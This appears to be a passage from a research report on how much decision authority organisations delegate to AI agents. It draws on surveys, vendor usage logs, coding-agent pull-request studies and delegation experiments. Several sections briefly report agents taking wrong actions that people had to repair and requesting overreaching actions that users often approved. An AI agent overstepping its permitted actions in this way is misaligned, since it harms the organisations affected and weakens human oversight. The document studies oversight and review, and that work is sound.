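In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported at least one agent issue or near miss in the past year that required someone to intervene or repair something. The figure includes wrong actions that a control blocked before they had any effect. EY did not measure severity, so the 99% could include both a company whose payment software stopped one mistaken refund and a company that lost millions. Among organisations that reported a wrong action, somewhat more than a third had at least one that they failed to stop before it took effect.

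Other surveys also find that far fewer respondents report serious problems than report any problem. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) reports that 97% of organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, for instance because the agent kept repeating a failed step, while 36% said such a session had materially affected their budget or operations. In Ivanti's survey, 68% of IT professionals had seen AI make errors with potential operational impact, made up of 52% who said their team caught the errors in time and 16% who said some had reached live systems.

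ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports that organisations in an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives had an average of 54 agent incidents in a year that required human correction. Of these, 17%, or about nine per organisation, were serious incidents that took more than four hours to contain. Exposed data or a security breach was involved in 37% of the serious incidents.

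The surveys don't report how many actions the agents took, so none of these figures is an error rate. Fifty-four incidents would be alarming in 1,000 actions but impressive in ten million. A company that monitors its agents closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. So the figures are good evidence that agents often need human correction, but a manager couldn't use them to work out whether review is worth its cost.

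Many organisations also lack the means to respond quickly. About a third of EY's respondents did not report being able to halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. In Cognizant's survey, only 46% had defined when a person steps in for most of their workflows, and 32% had software that automatically stops an agent stuck in a loop.

### Barriers that managers name

Managers most often mention reliability, security and control as concerns. In EY's survey, 55% of respondents put agents' reliability or judgement among their top three barriers to deployment. TCS found that security, risk and governance shaped decisions about AI more than cost, speed or ease of deployment. In IBM's survey, nearly six in ten respondents named security and compliance as top barriers to scaling agents.

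How obstacles rank depends heavily on which answers respondents can choose from. Data problems came first in Deloitte's survey, where 72% said they lacked unified, accessible data, 70% didn't feel able to trust and govern agents, and 67% found integration too costly and complex. When Ivanti asked IT staff for their organisation's biggest obstacle, 14% named data, fewer than named governance, skills or technology. In Genpact's earlier survey, the most common choice for top obstacle was unprepared business processes, at 33%. A company can't easily tell an agent how to handle an unusual order if nobody has written down how it's done.

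Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle so far, since only about one in five of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The effect of regulation is harder to isolate, because surveys tend to combine it with other concerns in one answer option. A manager who ticks "governance, security or compliance" may fear a fine, a data leak or an agent that gets things wrong. Genpact's earlier survey listed regulatory exposure separately, and it was one of the biggest barriers to giving agents broad autonomy, along with reputational risk, unexplained decisions and unclear accountability. Only 22% of organisations in that survey were comfortable granting such autonomy.

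## What usage records from AI companies show

Surveys depend on what managers know about their own organisation and are willing to report. Companies that sell AI have more direct evidence, because every instruction to their hosted agents and every action the model requests passes through their computers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published several studies based on records of this activity. The studies show in detail how much work people hand to agents, but cover less completely what agents are allowed to do without asking.

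### Classifying conversations that nobody reads

To protect customers' privacy, researchers at these companies have a language model read the conversations. At Anthropic, the model receives the transcript of a session and a fixed question, such as which of nine kinds of work the session involved, and answers with a label. The researchers see only totals that cover a minimum number of users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to study Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work.

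Researchers can check some of the labels against other data. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. OpenAI compared labels with the job titles of a small sample of its own employees, and the model had classified over 90% of the engineers as developers. But logs don't record who really made a decision or whether the user was paying attention, so those labels depend on the model's interpretation of the transcript. The minimum group size also keeps rare uses, such as one company giving an agent unusual authority, out of the totals.

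Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions with Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. The recorded mix of work shifted around 11 May, apparently because the labelling system changed, so Anthropic used only sessions from after that date. Of these, 33.4% were business operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets and compiling reports, 16.4% were writing and other content, 1.3% were legal and compliance work, and 0.8% were customer support. Most of this work is preparation for somebody else's decision, so a company could use Cowork heavily without delegating many decision rights.

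### Longer turns and fewer approvals

Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, a period Anthropic calls a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th-percentile turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

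After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, turn length depends a good deal on who uses the product and for what. Experienced users may also have been handing over larger jobs while newcomers with small ones kept the median steady.

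The study's figures on approval are more informative about latitude. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, but users can have it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. In the refund example, these users had moved from approving each proposal to watching the agent or leaving it alone.

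It is harder to tell whether experience caused the move. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Anthropic also notes that some people may simply have been changing the default to suit themselves.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase could occur because users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop it, whereas those who approve every action can simply refuse one.

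Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in at least 19% the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. The study does not count the errors that users failed to notice, so we can't tell from it whether watching an agent works as well as approving its actions.

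Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user then decides, but the agent has drawn up the options, and Park argued that a system can gain real authority in this situation.

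Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (requests by the model to use a tool) from software that its customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, where approving each step becomes less practical. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because its checks showed that the classifier used to detect human involvement sometimes reported it where there was none. However, customers may also review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't observe, which would make the true figure higher.

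Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be higher, because an agent may take dozens of harmless steps before one that matters. If a refund agent reads 124 records for each job and then makes a payment it can't recover, 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but every job includes one. The sample also gives extra weight to work with many steps, and nearly half of it was software engineering.

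### Whether agents could handle more than they are allowed

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between how much autonomy models could handle and how much people give them. If the gap is real, how fast authority spreads depends more on people's willingness to grant it than on further progress in AI.

Part of the argument is that the longest turns grew steadily. If autonomy depended only on what models can do, turn length should have jumped with each new model. Growing trust would explain a steady rise, but Anthropic acknowledges that product improvements or users attempting larger jobs would too.

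Anthropic also looked at how its own staff used Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Interventions could have fallen because the agent got better and needed less help. We can't tell from these figures how it would have performed with even fewer interventions.

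METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, roughly a seventh of that time. This may not mean that even the most trusting users allow the model only a seventh of what it can do, because METR's estimate is based on how long a person would take, while turn length is how long the model worked.

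But METR's five hours measure how long a task takes a person, while the 42 minutes measure how long the model ran. An agent that finished a five-hour job in 20 minutes without supervision would appear in the records as a 20-minute turn, even though its user had given it complete freedom. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences. Anthropic explains these differences and states in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two measures, but its main text still takes them together as a sign that the latitude agents are given lags behind their ability.

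A 50% success rate is also a poor basis for leaving an agent alone. Under the review rule, if a $10 review catches 80% of errors, checking the work of an agent that fails half the time pays once an error costs more than $25, and most five-hour jobs have more than that at stake. Some of the gap is probably sensible caution, but the records don't show how much. An experiment could help separate sensible from excessive caution by giving similar jobs to agents with different permissions and comparing the results. The figures come from late 2025 and early 2026, and much stronger models have come out since, so they don't describe the current gap.

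### Who plans and who executes

An Anthropic study from June 2026 covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

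For example, a shop's employee might ask for a page where customers can upload photographs of broken goods, and decide that it is finished when it works on a phone. Claude then chooses the code and where to store the photographs. A count of these decisions gives each the same weight, even though the choice of storage may matter more legally than anything the employee specified.

The count comes closer to measuring real authority than formal authority, because the employee can overrule Claude's choice of storage but may never look at it. The 70% and 20% are averages over seven months, so by themselves they can't show whether planning is also gradually moving to the agent.

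Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. The average was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. In roughly 2% of sessions, the average was above 100 actions per instruction, far more than most people would want to approve one by one.

People who knew the subject well handed over longer stretches of work. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Sessions were also more likely to succeed when the user knew the subject. Under a strict standard that required evidence such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of sessions succeeded for intermediate users and above, compared with 15% for novices. This suggests that people who delegate heavily aren't necessarily ignorant or lazy. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts,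 so users who express themselves precisely may have scored better on both.

The study also left out sessions in which a program starts Claude Code and nobody converses with it, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People presumably make very few decisions in those sessions, so the 70% probably overstates their share of planning across all Claude Code use.

### The same work in different products

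How much people delegate depends partly on the product they use. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic had a model rate Claude's autonomy in each session from 1 to 5. The scale reflects how much the user leaves to Claude's judgement, so a translation scores low and building a website scores high. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in Cowork or the ordinary chat product.

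About a third of that difference came from the kinds of output people asked for, and the rest came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. When people produced a blog post or an article, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human instruction. Claude Code users more often choose Anthropic's most capable models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions that ran on Sonnet, a mid-range model. The design of a product, or the kind of person it attracts, therefore seems to matter more here than the model.

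People may not always delegate more as they gain experience. In an earlier edition by Anthropic (2026), which covered a week in February, people who had signed up at least six months before were less likely than newer users to give Claude a task with just a brief instruction, and more likely to work on it in several rounds. Automated use had also fallen sharply since November in traffic from customers' own software. Experience may lead people to approve a coding agent's actions automatically but to stay more involved in a chat window.

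### Few users, many tokens

OpenAI's records show how far breadth and depth can diverge. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. They measured depth by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes, in Codex and in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The table covers the four weeks to 11 June.

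| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

If nearly everyone with an organisational account also used ChatGPT, these figures imply that a Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. For personal accounts, the ratio was at least 20.

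The same records can therefore make Codex use look high or low, depending on whether its share is measured across all tokens or for the average user. Codex produced 88.3% of all the tokens generated by engineers with organisational accounts, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. Among legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. A small number of heavy users explains most of the difference.

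Token counts also overstate how many tasks have moved to agents. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) points out that agents typically produce more output because they carry out longer jobs with more steps. Comparing Codex with ChatGPT doesn't cleanly separate agent use from chat either, because some people only chatted with Codex and others used ChatGPT as an agent. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns used an outside tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns.

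Codex use at OpenAI's enterprise customers has grown fastest outside engineering. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of weekly users has grown 108-fold in legal work since February, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering. Few lawyers used Codex to begin with, so even 108-fold growth could leave most of them not using it. If one in 1,000 had used it in February, the share would now be about 11%.

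OpenAI also compares "frontier firms", the top 10% of customers by tokens per user, with typical firms. Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June. This is good evidence that the gap in usage is growing. It can't show that frontier firms get better results, because OpenAI selected them by usage. OpenAI also sells that usage, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

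People have been asking agents to do larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request to Codex would take an experienced person. The share of people with personal accounts who sent at least one request in a month estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data, and someone who sends more requests is more likely to include a large one. The measure also counts requests whether or not Codex completed them.

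Running several agents at once is still unusual outside OpenAI. About two-thirds of Codex users with organisational accounts never did so in the week the study examined, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more running at some point. OpenAI's staff have no limits on use and plenty of training, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary firm, but they show how quickly habits can change. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens was close to zero in January, reached about 20% by early April and rose to 75% within a month, during a company-wide effort to adopt it.

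Most of this evidence concerns coding agents, but Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also offers a general-purpose agent that operates a web browser. According to a summary by Johnston and colleagues, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that early users gave it a wide range of tasks, including shopping, travel and job-related ones. Anthropic notes that productivity and learning were the largest categories. A later Perplexity study compared similar tasks in its search product and in a more autonomous one called Computer. Computer did much more of the work, took less time and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. Categories such as shopping don't show how much authority users delegated, since they would include both an agent that compares prices and one that places the order.

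### People as the bottleneck

The autumn figures suggest that human attention has become scarce at the most intensive users. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents employees worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the study assumed a 40-hour week for people and added up the running time of all agents, including those started by other agents. It adds that the ratio doesn't mean agents did six times as much work.

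The ratio of agent hours to working hours limits how closely employees can supervise their agents. An employee whose agents run for 240 hours in a 40-hour week has at most ten minutes to supervise each hour of agent work, even with nothing else to do. Non-technical employees would need half the working week just to read everything their agents wrote.

Yet *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the study's finding that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. If agents never had to wait, sessions would take a fifth of the time, which gives employees a strong reason to let them continue without checking in. More latitude wouldn't remove all the waiting, because an agent that has finished its job needs a new one. An idle agent also costs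 far less than an idle employee, and Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

OpenAI's figures for the European Union show that use of its agents was still growing quickly in the autumn. Adnkronos' *IA agentica nell'Unione Europea, crescono le PMI ma resta il divario* reports that the number of weekly agent users at small organisations (up to 200 users) grew 8.1-fold between May and early October. Agents produced over half of all output tokens at OpenAI's enterprise customers in the EU, but the share ranged from 22% in Slovenia to 85% in Lithuania. A few heavy users in small countries could account for much of that difference.

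### Why usage is a poor measure of authority

Token counts and session lengths may not show how much authority an agent has. They could be identical for an agent that fills in a refund form for a clerk and one that pays the customer itself. If a shop raised its agent's spending limit, usage might even fall, because the agent would write fewer explanations for the clerk.

Permission settings are more informative, but they are hard to compare across products. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that its permission policy covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. In its agent mode, they couldn't set a policy for the remote browser at all. Claude Code's 40% auto-approval rate among experienced users is therefore partly due to the product offering that option.

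An approval in the log is also weak evidence that anybody reviewed the action. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of an agent's requests to take overreaching actions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched their agents more or less closely depending on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, the time they had and how tired they were. A user may therefore supervise an agent much less closely by evening without having changed any settings.

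To measure AI agents' latitude properly, researchers would need to know what limit applied to each action, whether a person could have stopped the action, and how long that person spent reviewing it.

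## Evidence from software projects

Usage records stop when a session ends, so they can't show what happened to the work afterward. In public software projects, outsiders can see whether anybody reviewed an agent's changes, accepted them or later had to undo them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also describes software as by far the most advanced use of generative AI. Software is therefore the best-documented case of delegation to agents, though not necessarily a typical one.

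### Why software came first

An agent can check much of its own code. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a change, and ordinary software compiles the program and runs the project's tests. Any error messages go back to the model, which tries again. An agent repairing a shop's refund page may fail several times before its user looks at its work. The tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, but they are fast and inexpensive to run.

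Programmers can also undo changes, because they save their work in commits that a project can later reverse. A contributor usually adds commits to the main version of a program by opening a pull request, which other people can inspect before one of them merges (accepts) it. Projects already used this procedure for human contributors, so an agent could start on the second step of authority, where it proposes and a person approves, without new controls. Reversing a commit restores the code, but it does not undo everything the code did while it was running, such as deleting customers' records.

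### Counting the projects that use agents

Coding agents leave traces in software projects. A project may contain a file of standing instructions for the agent, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. A commit may list an agent as co-author, or a pull request may come from a branch (a separate line of work on the code) whose name begins with "codex/".

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of more than 50 agents. As of 21 February 2026, 12.08% of the projects had files left by agents, and 11.51% of the rest had traces in their commits, for a total of 22.20%. The high estimate is 28.66%. The same team estimated 15% to 20% in 2025.

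The figure could be too low because users can turn off most of the traces that agents leave. It could also overstate use, since a project counts even if somebody set up an agent once and forgot about it. Younger projects adopt agents more often, so the result depends on the ages of the projects in the sample.

A newer census by Khosravani and Mockus (2026), *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, covers 180 million repositories (the stores that hold projects' code and history) up to April 2026, but it has no comparable adoption rate. It found Claude's configuration files in 21,078 projects, or about one for every 8,500 repositories, but that is only one agent, and many of the repositories are presumably abandoned or personal. The census is more useful for showing how much the results depend on the detection method. Searching for Claude Code's own account found only 3.3% of the commits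 that a combination of methods could attribute to Claude Code. Counting pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed Claude Code, while counting commits missed nearly all the projects that used Codex.

All these figures measure how widely agents are used. Two others measure how much work agents do. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code had signed or written more than 5% of all public commits by early 2026, probably an undercount. By June, agents were opening over 17 million pull requests a month, according to GitHub figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026).

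### What happens to an agent's changes

Two studies published in September 2026 track agents' pull requests after submission. Their data cover only December 2024 to July 2025, when the agents studied used much weaker models than those available at publication.

The share of this work that people review varies between samples. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), the same research found that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that took place.

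*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 repositories, mostly from prominent AI developers, using data up to June 2026. Review was more common there. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The share was typically 8 points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. The share fell below 30% for accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter.

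These records may miss some reviews because, as Treude and Baltes point out, a programmer who checks a change while talking to the agent may leave no comment on the pull request. A recorded approval may also no longer come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites a September 2026 announcement by GitHub that its Copilot review tool can now approve pull requests. A project that treats that approval as sufficient has delegated the decision to accept a change as well as the work.

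Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared five agents with human contributors to popular projects.

| Who wrote the change | Share merged | Share of merged changes reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |

The merge rates are a poor guide to quality. Copilot's agent works in a draft pull request, so its failed attempts stay on record, but changes that a user discards before opening a pull request can't be counted. Rejection also doesn't always mean the agent failed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) lists duplicates, abandonment by reviewers and failing tests among the main causes of rejection. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests reflected clear agent failures.

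People also give different agents different work. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) studied 489 Python projects, with data to November 2025. Maintainers had merged 90% of Codex's closed pull requests but only 38% of Devin's. Narrow, well-defined tasks generally had higher merge rates, so an agent that people use for easier jobs will look better.

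The mix of projects can even reverse a comparison between agents and people. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents that didn't disclose their involvement, compared with 78.9% of those from people. But within the same project, and after adjusting for size, the merge rate was 4 percentage points lower for these agents than for people, and 10 points lower for agents that disclosed their involvement. Undisclosed agents presumably did more of their work in projects that accept nearly all pull requests.

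Kraishan's revert rates have a similar weakness, because about 70% of the agents' pull requests came from projects outside the human sample. The method also counts any revert in the file that a pull request changed most, so it may include reverts of someone else's work.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' and people's merged changes within the same projects. They looked for later fixes to the same files, then used human annotators and a language model to judge whether each fix repaired the earlier change. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's had a verified repair. Within the same project, the odds of a verified repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the original change also made the repair in 69.6% of repairs to agents' work, though the study doesn't show who noticed the problem.

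Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest repair rate in this one, at 5.5%, so its ranking depends on the measure. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merged changes were no more likely than people's to introduce bugs. I conclude only that merged agent code in 2025 may have needed somewhat more repair than human code, but that most of it needed none that researchers could detect.

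### From writing code to shipping it

If most of the code that agents write survives, we might expect much more finished software. Demirer and colleagues tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone and return a pull request.

They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. A control group from the same year would have been unreliable, because many apparent non-users use AI tools that leave no public trace. The table shows the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

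| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The cumulative effect of all three generations was 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

Developers may adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy, which would exaggerate its effect. To check for this bias, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a 23% increase. This bias could therefore explain part of the 109% rise in commits, but not most of it. The evidence on releases is weaker, because they rose by 29% among Claude Code users but barely changed among users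 of Codex or GitHub's supervised agent.

To explain why the gains shrink, the paper models software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with more work, much of it human. If that output grows by a factor *A* and the other work stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

*G* = [*θA^ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is how strongly a stage depends on the previous one's output, and *σ* is how easily that output can substitute for the work added at the new stage. The autocomplete results are best fit by *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* = −3. With these values, the predicted increase in files from a 228% increase in lines of code (*A* = 3.28) is 54%, close to the measured 51%.

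With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59% and, after the four remaining stages, the number of releases by about 9%. Supervised agents exceeded that ceiling, probably because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The 9% isn't a forecast, since developers who write less code themselves can spend more time on everything else. But it suggests that agents will add more to finished software by taking on later stages than by writing code even faster.

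Before agents spread, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps were released each month. In April 2026, the number was about 100,000. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have had time to find them.

### Where review becomes the bottleneck

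Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, but they didn't measure how long people spent on reviews. Testing, design and deciding what to build also take time, so the claim that review in particular is scarce depends on other evidence.

Treude and Baltes collected 50 documents about how coding agents are changing collaboration. Review capacity was the most common problem, named in 35 of them. They also report figures from Faros AI, which sells software analytics. The median time in review was 441.5% higher during its customers' periods of highest AI use than during their periods of lowest use, and the number of pull requests merged without review was 31.3% higher. Vendors wrote many of the 50 documents, and some of those vendors sell review tools.

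In the repositories Bodkin and colleagues studied, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. If the total time spent on review hadn't grown, each line would have received about a third as much of it. A project could still report that people reviewed 80% of its pull requests, but much like the refund manager with 48 seconds per case, those people would have little time to check the work.

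A shortage of reviewers can also lead projects to tighten control. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. Treude and Baltes found such restrictions in actual use more often than any other response. Zed, which makes a code editor, instead loosened control on one of its own projects by turning off pull requests. Developers on that project review and merge changes in conversations with agents.

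### Whether other professions will follow

Evidence from software projects suggests that as agents prepare more of other office work, people will be unable to keep up with reviewing it, and organisations will come under pressure to let agents decide. This could happen at a very different speed than in software, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields.

Checking an agent's work is often harder outside software. A lawyer has no test suite for a contract, and a badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later. The agent gets no error message to learn from, and the firm can't quickly measure the agent's error rate, which it would need to know before dropping review. Accounting is closer to programming because totals have to balance, but balanced accounts can still put an expense in the wrong category.

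How easily work can be undone depends more on the task than on the profession. A lawyer can rewrite a draft as easily as a programmer can reverse a commit, but a software company can't take back a leak of customers' data. We should therefore expect people in many fields to delegate drafting to agents well before they delegate filing documents or making payments.

Some kinds of work could change faster than software development. In the stage model, a gain shrinks less the closer it is to the final product. Code has to pass through several stages before a customer can use it, but a refund is complete once the shop pays it. A shop that trusted its agent to settle refunds would therefore get most of the benefit immediately.

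Liability may matter most where the law requires a qualified person to sign off. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding by Treude that coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the code. The user can still largely decide how carefully to check it. By contrast, Bodkin and colleagues point to rules that require people or their knowledge to be certified in nuclear operation, drug manufacturing and financial reporting. A company in such a field can't remove a required signature just because reviews are no longer worth the effort. Agents could do as much of the work there as they do in software, while a person keeps the formal right to decide.

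## Experiments on handing over decisions and checking the results

Surveys and usage records can show how much people delegate, but not whether they would have done better by delegating more or less. Researchers can test that in an experiment by giving people different ways of working with an AI. They can also plant errors in the AI's output and count the ones reviewers miss, which surveys and usage records can't show because nobody recorded those errors.

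### When people give up control

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. Players took turns offering trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and each colour was worth a different amount to each player. Everybody played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the AI recommended a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself and the player couldn't veto it. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

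| The AI's role | Players who would choose it for another game | Players who used it for at least one proposal | Change in the group's gains, in points of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 72% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | 62% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | 65% | +8.4 |

The remaining 21% would rather have played without AI. Players liked the adviser best, but only the delegate seems to have helped their groups much.

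The evidence for the delegate's advantage is weak, and chance may well have inflated the estimate of 8.4 points. The p-value was 0.033 before correction for testing three roles and 0.10 after, and the groups without AI came from an earlier study. Those groups achieved 53.7% of the possible gains, so adding 8.4 points gives 62.1%. That is more than the 59.5% that all-AI groups achieved in simulations, even though people in the delegate games proposed over half of the accepted trades themselves.

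Zhu and colleagues think the adviser and coach helped less because players altered or ignored good suggestions, but this explains only part of the pattern. Accepted trades that began with an AI proposal were about as numerous and as valuable with the adviser as with the delegate. The main difference was in the trades people proposed without help, which were worth 16% more in the delegate games. The researchers suggest the delegate's offers improved the market for everyone, but it isn't obvious why similar offers from the adviser wouldn't have done the same.

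Participants had reason to prefer the adviser. The instructions deliberately didn't reveal that the AI bargained better than people, and it makes sense to want a veto over an agent whose ability you don't know. *Delegating or Doing?*, a 2026 study of how people use agents, cites earlier research that also found a strong preference for keeping a person in charge. In that research, willingness to delegate was more closely related to trust than to the task's difficulty or risk.

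### Trust after visible errors

Psychologists had studied this reluctance well before language models. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it "algorithm aversion" in 2015, reporting that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when they would have done better using it. Participants in that research bet on the predictions of either a person or an algorithm, according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026). In a 2018 follow-up, people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly, which may be another reason Zhu and colleagues' players liked the adviser.

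Newer experiments suggest that people lose trust in an AI only if they find out it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two answers to choose from. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The researchers used the first four conversations to give the model a good or bad record, and the fifth to test whether people still followed its advice.

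When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, they followed it 38% and 48% of the time, respectively, so a bad record didn't make them follow the model less. People also didn't start out distrustful. In the experiment that compared advisers, they followed the AI 83% of the time and other people 65% of the time.

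The questions were unusually difficult, and a separate group of students had answered only 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. An experienced clerk would have more knowledge to use in checking an agent's work. But companies often lack feedback too, and what they get can be one-sided. A shop will hear from customers whose refunds its agent wrongly refused, but rarely from those it wrongly paid.

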